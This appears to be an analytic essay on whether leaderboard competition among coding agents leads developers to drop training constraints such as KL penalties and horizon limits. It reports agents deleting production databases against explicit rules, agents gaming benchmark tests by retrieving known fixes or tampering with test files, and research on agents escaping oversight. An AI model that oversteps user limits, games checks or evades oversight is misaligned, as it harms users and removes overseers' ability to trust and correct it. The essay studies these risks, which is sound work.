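# Benchmark competition among coding agents and its effect on training constraints

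## The claim and the concepts it uses

A coding agent is a language model that works on software with little supervision. It reads files, runs commands, checks the output, and continues until it finishes or runs out of time. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes the model's results, or *launch scores*, on a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Some AI safety researchers fear that a developer competing for the highest launch score will reward its model only for finishing tasks and will drop any restriction on training that lowers the score, even one that helps keep the agent within the limits its users set.

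*SWE-bench* (2023) is one of the two benchmarks that matter most here. An agent receives the code of a real Python project and the text of a bug report or feature request, and must change the code to resolve it. Tests that the agent cannot see then determine whether it succeeded. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the tests that failed before the fix must now pass, and those that passed before must still pass.

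According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a self-contained computing environment and a test script. The agent has to do a whole job at the command line, such as building a Linux kernel from source, and its score is the share of tasks it solves.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a *harness*, the software that supplies tools, prompts, time limits and retries. Both benchmarks measure the model and harness together. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each pairing of model and harness because the harness can affect the result.

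### A failing test and a forbidden database

For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to make a failing test pass in an online shop's code without touching the production database, which holds customers' orders. The test fails because a table lacks a column. The agent could build a fix on a test copy of the database, which takes longer and may not work, or it could stop and ask. It could also use a password it has found to add the column to the production database, which would make the test pass but violate the engineer's limit.

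Something close to this has happened at least twice. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports the case of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during routine work and deleted the production database and the backups. According to the company's founder, the agent had rules against destructive commands without a user's approval. The company later recovered the data. Fortune (2025) describes a Replit agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite explicit instructions to wait for human approval.

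Neither report attributes the deletion to how the model was trained. Both agents produced apologetic explanations, but a model writes those on request and after the fact, so they are poor evidence about causes. Replit's remedies were also outside training. Its chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and work on a planning-only mode for the agent. An agent's harness can therefore enforce a limit that its training failed to instil, so losing a training constraint may be less alarming than it looks.

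### Attempt, check, reward, update

Developers teach models to act as agents largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training changes the *policy*, which is the model seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to its next actions. After the failing test, the shop agent's policy might assign a high probability to reading more code, a modest one to asking the engineer, and a tiny one to logging in to the live database.

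*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole loop for a model trained at Amazon. The agent gets a task in plain language and a sandbox, a sealed computer in which it can run any shell command. After the agent has run tens to hundreds of commands and stopped, the system uploads the tests into the sandbox, runs them on the state the agent left, and returns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. An update then shifts the policy towards the attempts that scored well, and the loop repeats. On about 4,000 tasks, this stage of training raised the model's SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8% and its Terminal-Bench score from 38.8% to 40.2%, though the SWE-bench gain was gone by the end of the later stages.

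An *outcome reward* is a signal that depends only on whether the finished task passes a check. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) states that the tests examine the state of the environment, regardless of how the agent reached it.

Many training recipes, including that of Chang and colleagues, compare several attempts by the model at the same task. Suppose the shop agent makes eight attempts and two pass, one by building a proper fix on the test copy and the other by altering the live database. In one of the six failures, it stops and asks for permission. The average reward is 0.25. In the simplest form of the method, each attempt's weight is its reward minus that average, so both passes get +0.75 and training makes both kinds of behaviour more likely. All six failures get −0.25, including the one in which the agent asked for permission.

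The arithmetic does not favour breaking the rule over obeying it, but the check does not cover the rule. If a developer added a test that the live database is unchanged, the second pass would become a failure, and the same procedure would then discourage breaking the rule. The effect of any outcome reward therefore depends heavily on what its tests leave out.

### Reward hacking and deference

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines *reward hacking* as achieving a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. For coding agents, it is enough to define it more narrowly as passing the check without doing what the task was meant to require.

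This problem has also occurred in practice. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that looked up the finished repair in a project's version history or recovered the target code from leftover copies on the disk. In one early run, this happened in 12.33% of all attempts at one family of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The developers then removed the leaks and protected the test files. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an agent on SWE-bench tasks, reports that the agent tried to make files unchangeable, which can jam the environment or rig the test. It recommends filtering the commands the agent may run.

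Outcome reward does not produce such behaviour by itself, however. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports how training on ordinary coding tasks affected two models that had already received character training, one through assigned rules and the other through rules grounded in values. It measured how often they cheated on coding problems whose tests conflict with the instructions. On one set of these problems, both models cheated less than before. On another, the cheating rate stayed at 0.5% in the first model and rose to 6.4% in the second, compared with 52% and 13% after training on tasks that the experimenters had made easy to cheat. But on a separate test of reward hacking, the first model's rate rose from 23% to 30%, and both models lied somewhat more on a test of honesty. Still, whether the training tasks could be cheated mattered far more than whether the models were trained on outcomes.

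*Deference* is an agent's readiness to accept correction, interruption and stated limits, even when ignoring them would finish the task. An agent can lack deference without reward hacking. If the shop agent writes a good fix and also runs it against the live database to make sure it works, it has done the work that the test was meant to check, but it has ignored the engineer's limit. Reward hacking can also occur without breaking any limit a user set, as when an agent cheats by copying an old repair from the version history. Evidence about reward hacking is therefore only indirect evidence about deference, although studies of training measure reward hacking much more often.

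### Two constraints on training

One proposal for keeping agents deferential is to limit how far the policy moves during training. The developer keeps a frozen earlier version of the model, the *reference policy*, and compares the trained policy with it as training proceeds. A *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler measure of difference, reduces the reward as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy. If the reference policy would alter the live database in one attempt in a thousand, a trained policy that does so in half its attempts has made that action five hundred times as likely, and the penalty lowers its reward.

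*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes the safety argument most directly. An agent that pursues an imperfect reward very successfully may find that it can get more reward by escaping human oversight. A developer can guard against such strategies without listing them all in advance by keeping the agent close to a trusted policy, so that very bad outcomes that were unlikely under that policy stay unlikely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports the general idea with a related method that compares how often two policies reach given situations. A flawed reward may track the true goal well enough under the original policy but stop tracking it after intensive training, and staying close to the original policy can prevent this.

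Cohen and colleagues doubt how far the protection goes. A reference policy that imitates people still gives some probability to actions people would never take, especially in unfamiliar situations, and a capable agent can exploit this. Staying close to the reference policy also preserves any unwanted behavior it already has, such as logging in to live databases whenever a test fails. Cohen and colleagues grant that the approach limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. It gives up the policies with the highest reward, which links it to benchmark scores.

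The other constraint is a *horizon limit*, which is any restriction on how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, whether by a cap on the number of turns, by discounting later rewards or by approval of each step. Without such a limit, an early step under an outcome reward earns credit for whatever it makes possible later. If the shop agent copies a database password at its third step and uses it at its thirtieth to make the test pass, training strengthens both steps.

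Farquhar and colleagues propose a strict version. Training considers only the reward for the current step, and an overseer supplies the foresight by judging, before the outcome is known, how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. Copying the password would then earn credit only if the overseer thought it a good idea at the time. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive from its training to set up reward hacks at later steps or to tamper with later oversight. In one of their experiments, an agent wrote test cases and then the code to satisfy them. It learned to write trivially easy tests under ordinary training but not under the restricted training.

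This protection is also partial. The method does not prevent a single bad step that the overseer likes, and an agent limited to plans that humans can recognise as good will miss good plans that humans cannot recognise.

### The claim in four links

With these terms in place, the claim reads as follows:

1. Launch scores matter to developers.
2. Developers therefore train their agents to maximize outcome reward.
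3. Constraints such as the KL penalty and horizon limits cost points.
4. Developers therefore drop them.

The first link, that developers care how they rank on coding benchmarks, is the easiest to begin supporting. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that version of SWE-bench as a standard metric in frontier model releases, even while announcing that OpenAI would stop reporting it. A headline in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* presents it as the benchmark on which everyone had been competing. But a developer can publish a score without caring about its rank. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives other uses for such results, including tracking progress and informing decisions about safety and deployment.

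The second link has a rival explanation. Customers want agents that finish the job, so developers would have reason to reward finished jobs even without leaderboards. The third link depends on measuring the *score cost* of a constraint, which is the number of benchmark points a developer loses by keeping it. This number may be zero or negative, because some constraints help performance. Chang and colleagues, for example, kept a small KL penalty in the stage that taught their model to search the web, because without it the policy's choices drifted towards randomness. A developer therefore doesn't need a safety motive to keep a penalty that steadies training, or a competitive motive to remove one that does nothing.

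The fourth link is *displacement*, which means that a developer drops or weakens a constraint because of competition and would otherwise have kept it. A constraint's absence from a training recipe is not enough to establish displacement, because the developer might have left it out even with less competition. The developer must already have used the constraint or been about to adopt it. A developer that removes a KL penalty to save memory has not displaced it in this sense unless competition for scores created the pressure to save memory.

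The two constraints differ greatly on this test. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models of the time used a KL penalty. By early 2026, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) noted that recent work sometimes omitted it. The KL penalty was therefore an established practice that could be displaced, and the open question is why some work dropped it. The strict horizon limit of Farquhar and colleagues was never standard. They advise against training today's systems with it because the risks it guards against are still limited, so a developer that does without it may be following their advice.

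Determining a developer's motive requires details about training that only some developers publish. Developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, often publish their training recipes, which sometimes show whether a KL penalty was used and what reason the developer gave for removing it. The largest developers of closed models mostly don't publish theirs. Even accounts of open models are often incomplete. Chang and colleagues complain that descriptions of this phase of training often read more like a system card, the document that describes a model at release, than like something another team could reproduce. The best evidence about training constraints therefore comes largely from developers other than those whose launch scores attract the most attention, and their motives may differ. A small laboratory with little computing power has reasons to simplify its training that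 a large one lacks, and a large one has more to gain or lose from its launch.

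## How launch scores are produced and what raises them

OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.5 solves 88.0% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). Anthropic ran the same model in a different harness and got about 81%. Terminal-Bench's official board lists the model at 83.4% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 78.2% with Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's maintainers. These four scores span almost ten points, largely because of choices testers make before the run, such as which harness to use.

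### From a task to a launch table

Developers also have some choice over which tasks to count. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but developers have left out some that don't run reliably on their machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%. In the worst case, where it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full 500 would be 71.6%. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks and expects the effect to be negligible, and later Anthropic releases used all 500.

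The developer then chooses the harness, the time limit, the machine on which the agent works, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before and between its actions. Official leaderboards differ in how many of these choices they leave to the developer. SWE-bench accepts any kind of system on its full Verified leaderboard, including systems that make several attempts and review them. It also has a comparison in which every model works in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line.

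The score also depends on how many times the agent attempts each task and how the developer combines the results. Averaging several attempts estimates how often the agent succeeds on the first try, which researchers call pass@1. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds gives a much higher figure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, on SWE-bench Verified. In one harness, the model solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt, 52.9% when at least one of five attempts had to succeed, and 15.5% when all five had to.

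The developer then lists the share of tasks that pass the checker in the launch table, next to scores for rival models. It may have tested those models itself, as Anthropic did with GPT-5.5.

### Harness, computation and time

The harness can change which model ranks higher. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 board, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code. In Terminus 2, Fable 5 leads with 80.4% to GPT-5.5's 78.2%. Both models do better in their own company's harness, but GPT-5.5 gains 5.2 points from it and Fable 5 only 2.7.

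Some score differences between harnesses arise because the model runs out of time in one of them. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving an OpenAI model from Codex CLI to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger time budget per task closed the gap.

Scores also depend on the computing resources available to the agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that varied only these resources and kept the model, harness and tasks the same. Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores were 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the benchmark's specifications strictly enforced. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly stopped the agent's environment from crashing. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they could not have solved before, for example by installing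 large packages that would otherwise have exhausted the memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

Developers can also raise scores by letting the model compute more. R&D World lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its ordinary mode and 91.9% in a mode that runs several agents. Increasing reasoning effort can add more than that. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), the coding-tool company Cursor reports running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench at five levels of effort. The score rose from 79.5% at the lowest level to 91.2% at the highest. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the project's history, the score rose only from 74.4% to 82.0%. About a third of the gain from extra effort disappeared once the agent could no longer look up the answer.

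### Faulty tests and known answers

SWE-bench takes its tasks from repairs that programmers have already made and published. This makes the benchmark realistic and easy to build, but each task's tests were written for one particular repair, and that repair is public. OpenAI's two audits found problems with both the tests and the public availability of the repairs.

The first audit, in February 2026, covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require specific details that a correct solution doesn't need. For instance, one task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description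 leaves out. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately picked the hard tasks.

Flaws like these lower scores because correct work fails. They also favour a model that has seen the answer. If those 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The record was already 80.9%. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web framework under repair, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

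OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word on some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

OpenAI retracted that recommendation after auditing Pro as well. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, human engineers judged 249 broken, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. Even if only 200 are broken, just 531 tasks (72.6%) are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so thin that incomplete work passes. Others test for requirements that the prompt omits, so a model can pass only by guessing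 them or by knowing the original fix.

An agent with internet access can look up a fix instead of remembering it. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project history stored in its sandbox. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen by about 55 points if the agent had needed every fix it looked up, so the agent could evidently have solved most of those tasks itself.

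Cursor sells its own coding agent and prefers its private benchmark, which is a reason for caution. But its own model, Composer 2.5, fell furthest, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Cursor also used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench removed later project history, so current copies should leak less.

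An earlier check, in November 2025, found little to worry about. SWE-bench (2025) compared the submissions on its boards with the official fixes. On Verified, an average of 6.7% matched exactly, and the one suspicious entry looked like an upload error. But this comparison detects only verbatim copies, so it would miss an agent that read the fix and then wrote its own version.

### Terminal-Bench and its repairs

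Terminal-Bench's maintainers have released more versions. Version 2.0 appeared in November 2025 with 89 tasks. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, explain that some tasks in the first version had stopped working reliably. One asked the agent to download a YouTube video, and YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. The maintainers released the new tasks with Harbor, software that runs the benchmark and also collects attempts for reinforcement learning, so a developer can use the same tool to train an agent and to score it. At first no model or agent reached 65% on the new version, according to *Terminal-Bench* (2026).

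Terminal-Bench's maintainers had already dealt with a dispute over time limits. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted an agent, OB-1, that appeared to take first place. The benchmark's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OpenBlock had given every task 30 minutes, although most allowed five. The maintainers accepted that this was a misunderstanding and removed the score. OpenBlock reran the agent with the proper limits and it came first again, so its lead had not depended on the extra time.

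A Terminal-Bench notice about the 2.0 leaderboard lists later, more serious cases. OB-1 contained encrypted solutions to the tasks, and OpenBlock apologised publicly after the maintainers removed the agent. QuantFlow's agent Pilot uploaded the test files as part of its set-up, which the company called an accident. In several attempts, ForgeCode fetched a solution from the internet and put it in its own instructions, and the maintainers rescored those attempts to zero.

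The notice distinguishes cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark or supplies answers, from reward hacking, in which the model finds the loophole. Submitters must now provide a full record of every successful attempt, and an AI judge checks these records for reward hacking. All three companies were building agents around models, and the notice doesn't accuse any of the large model developers. These cases are evidence that a high rank is worth cheating for, at least to a small company that needs attention, but none of them involved a change to how anyone trained a model.

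In May 2026 the maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and called the result version 2.1. Some tasks had depended on outside software that had since changed, some had too few resources for a valid solution, and some had tests that contradicted their instructions. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the repairs alone raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points. But the ranking of agents hardly changed. Across 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, where 1 would mean an identical order.

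Terminal-Bench 3.0 followed in July 2026 with 74 harder tasks, and the best models' scores fell to about 34%. The benchmark now copies the agent's finished work into a separate container before testing it, which blocks many ways of tampering with the tests. Agents can still use the internet but are told not to look for solutions. The harder tasks also widened the gaps between models' scores. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0.

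A month later, version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave every remaining task a limit of eight hours, which Terminal-Bench says the strongest models rarely or never reach. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were nearly tied on version 3.0, at 34.4% and 33.8%. On the 4.0 board, which Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reproduces, GPT-5.6 Sol has 37.3% and Fable 5 has 44.5%, although neither model changed. The longer limit is a likely reason Fable 5 gained more, but the changed tasks and luck may account for part of the difference.

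The maintainers also adopted a rule for version numbers. A new first number means everyone must rerun the tasks, while a new second number means the checker has changed and old attempts need only a regrade. Version 4.1, in November 2026, was a regrade with hardened checkers. Such a regrade can lower the score of a model that passed by exploiting a weak test, long after its developer announced the score at launch.

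### What outcome training adds

Apart from memorized answers, nothing discussed so far involves changing the model's training. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) provide the best recent measurement of the effect of training in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They work at Surge AI, a data company that has an interest in showing that its tasks are useful.

The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-written tasks. Of these, 1,000 required changes to existing projects, as SWE-bench tasks do, and 700 were command-line jobs like Terminal-Bench's. The reward was the fraction of required checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke something in the project that had worked before. They used no KL penalty. They then tested the model on six benchmarks, after checking that none of the training tasks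 overlapped with them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Most of these figures come from a single run. The trained model solved five tasks on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks take hours, up from one before training. Neither that gain nor the one on SWE-bench Pro is statistically significant by itself, but the improvement pooled across the benchmarks is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). The improvement also holds on the benchmarks released after Surge had collected its training tasks (p = 0.004), and in the two harnesses the model had not trained in. Outcome training therefore seems to have taught the model something general about completing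 tasks. In the attempts that Mehta and colleagues read, the trained model lost track of fewer requirements and wrote better tests of its own work.

The study shows that a run can still gain many points when its reward includes a prohibition, in this case against breaking existing features. It doesn't show that leaving out the KL penalty helped, because it had no comparison run with the penalty. It also didn't measure deference.

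### Noise and narrow leads

Suppose an agent attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them. If the tasks are a random sample of all similar tasks that could have been written, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get on an unlimited number of such tasks. For 500 tasks at 80%, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. For 66 tasks at 60%, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 66), or about 6 percentage points.

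Repeated attempts reduce only part of this error. Suppose an agent always solves 28 of the 66 tasks, never solves 15, and solves each of the other 23 half the time, for an expected score of about 60%. More attempts average out the random variation on those 23 tasks, but they don't reduce the error from the random choice of the 66 tasks. Five attempts per task lower the standard error from 6 points to about 5.1, and unlimited attempts would lower it only to 4.8.

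Real agents show the same pattern. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Mistral's Devstral-2 ten times on SWE-bench Verified in one harness. Its scores averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for a single run at that level, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. For each agent they tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

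The error margins on leaderboards can mislead for this reason. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 board, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 64.8% (±3.1) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is second with 61.8% (±2.9), a difference equivalent to two tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol follow, tied at 58.2%. Snorkel AI explains that the error margins reflect only the variation between runs.

Comparisons between models are somewhat safer than single scores, because the models face the same tasks. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every score, so part of the error cancels out. This helps little when the leaders are close. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and re-ranked 173 entries each time. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, but each came first in only about 30% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. The benchmark could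 not reliably order a top group of thirteen entries.

First place also tends to go to an entry that was lucky as well as good, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu and colleagues estimate that this effect inflated the leaders' score by 0.9 points. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

A developer can produce the same effect on purpose by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena does not measure coding agents, and nobody has documented the same practice for SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench. It would be harder to detect there, since a developer can run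 public tasks on its own machines as often as it likes. Picking the best result can raise the score even if the variants are equally good. The best of Devstral-2's ten identical runs scored 65.0%, 1.5 points above its average.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. That threshold seems too low for a benchmark with only 66 tasks.

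### Whether the other routes relieve the pressure

Suppose a training constraint lowers a developer's score by two points. GPT-5.5 gained more than that from a better harness, Opus 4.8 from a higher reasoning effort, and the model in Anthropic's experiment from a machine with more resources. The developer could keep the constraint and make up the points by other means. On this argument, having so many ways to raise scores should reduce the pressure on training constraints.

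Improving the harness while keeping the constraint works if the developer is aiming at a particular score, such as a round number or last year's record. It works less well for rank, because rivals can improve their harnesses too, and once they all have, the developer with the constraint is two points behind again. A developer that wants the highest possible score can both improve the harness and drop the constraint.

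Some leaderboards require every model to run in mini-SWE-agent, so developers can't raise their scores with a better harness and the remaining differences come mostly from the model. Allowing more time during the test doesn't change the turn budget in training, but a model that has never practised long attempts may not use eight hours well. Looser test limits could therefore make longer training attempts more attractive.

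Leaks and weak tests can affect training without any change to the reward formula. If a training environment leaks solutions, as SWE-bench Pro did, outcome reward strengthens the agent's habit of looking them up. Maco-RL reports this effect in its early runs. Sealed environments and hardened checkers make that habit less useful. They also remove easy points, so developers compete more on training.

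Two points is a third of the standard error of a single run on 66 tasks, so if a developer dropped a constraint to gain two points, any resulting change in rank would be indistinguishable from luck. A developer that only wanted to know how good its model was would have no reason to drop the constraint. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, observes that laboratories promote new models with these scores and that companies use them to choose tools. A buyer who looks only at the ranking will reward a half-point lead, whether or not it is real.

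## Why a developer might trade a constraint for rank

SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench do not measure deference, so a developer that gives up two points to keep its agent deferential has a lower score to show buyers and no deference score to offset it. Economists call this a multitask problem, and Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In one of their examples, a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. If the tests cover basic skills but not curiosity, a bigger bonus leads teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity, even if they value it.

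Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of effort between its score and its agent's deference. Each unit of effort on the score earns α. Effort on deference also earns something, because deference prevents embarrassing incidents, but each extra unit earns less than the one before. The developer puts effort into deference until the next unit would earn only α, and puts the rest into the score. If buyers start paying more for scores, α rises and the developer puts less effort into deference, although it cares about deference as much as before.

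This result holds only when the two goals compete. They didn't for Chang and colleagues, who kept a small KL penalty because it made training more stable. A bigger reward for scores would have given them more reason to keep it. When the goals do compete, Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the reward for the measured task, in some cases down to a flat wage. An employer can do that, but no one person or group sets the reward for a launch score, because it comes from many buyers and investors who act separately.

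### What a lost point does to the chance of ranking first

If two developers have equally able models and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, each developer ranks first half the time. The gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. If one developer keeps a constraint that lowers its score by 1 point, it ranks first only when the random errors offset that loss, which happens about 36% of the time. Its chance of ranking first falls to 24% if the constraint lowers its score by 2 points, and to about 4% if it lowers it by 5.

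Suppose first place is worth V more to the developer than second place, and the developer would lose L if its agent caused a serious incident. If a one-point constraint lowers the probability of such an incident by q, the developer profits from keeping it when qL is greater than 0.14V. With invented figures of $100 million for V and $500 million for L, a one-point constraint has to lower the probability by more than 2.8 percentage points to be worth keeping, and a five-point constraint by about 9.

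L includes only the model developer's own losses. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database, the immediate damage was to PocketOS and its customers. If the developer loses little from such an incident, L is small and the constraint is harder to justify commercially, however much harm it prevents.

The rival has the same choice. Dropping a one-point constraint raises either developer's chance of ranking first by about 14 percentage points, whatever the other does. If qL is less than 0.14V, both developers drop it, and each again has a 50% chance of ranking first, but with a less deferential agent. Both would have done better under an agreement to keep the constraint.

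Benchmark noise weakens this incentive. With an error of 6 points, which is typical of a single run on 66 tasks, the one-point constraint lowers the chance of ranking first only from 50% to 45%. With an error of half a point, the chance would fall to 8%. More precise benchmarks would tell buyers more, but each point a developer gives up for safety would also reduce its chance of ranking first by more. The number of rivals also matters. Among five equally able developers, with errors of 2 points again, the constraint halves the chance of ranking first, from 20% to about 10%.

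### Racing models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more dramatic version of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model also includes the teams' enmity, meaning how much they mind a rival winning safely.

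When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level, the second team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. More teams and more enmity can increase the danger. Information about capabilities, which a public leaderboard supplies, also increases it, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to take risks.

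In the model, teams compete in a single race for one prize, and a safety precaution always slows the team that takes it. Developers of coding agents launch new AI models several times a year, so a developer that comes second can try again within months. First place in any one launch should therefore be worth much less than the prize in the model.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes three reasons for a laboratory to hurry: it wants its reward sooner, it bears only part of the catastrophic risk that its speed adds, and it can take a commercial prize from its rivals by getting ahead. Gan measures each by how much cumulative risk would have to fall for a laboratory to accept one more month of delay. With three laboratories, impatience accounts for 0.25% a month, the shared risk for 0.50%, and competition for the prize for 7.5%. The laboratories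 get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a rule that bound all three.

The contest's apparent dominance in these numbers depends on its strength, which Gan chose so that the model would reproduce an assumed racing speed. The contest's share of the extra catastrophic risk also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest first and 39% if Gan removes the shared-risk problem first. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the risk it creates gives three times the weight to every private gain. Gan also holds safety effort fixed, so the laboratories in the model choose only how much computing power to spend on research. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety effort from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they raced faster in response, and the probability of catastrophe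 fell only from 75% to 54%.

### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the player in front at the end won a prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the task. The probability of this loss rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

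Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found almost no difference (a standardised effect of 0.03). A person's taste for risk, which they measured separately, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. The estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when Fernández Domingos and Han left out a variable for the player's first move. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The response to the rival's behaviour looks more robust. In the simpler version, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times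 the odds of choosing it too, but this effect fell just short of significance in the type of regression the researchers had originally planned.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition. Choosing Unsafe also gave a higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player did. At most, the results suggest that players match a rival's risks. That would matter here if developers learned that a competitor had dropped a constraint, but they often can't find out because the largest developers publish little about their training.

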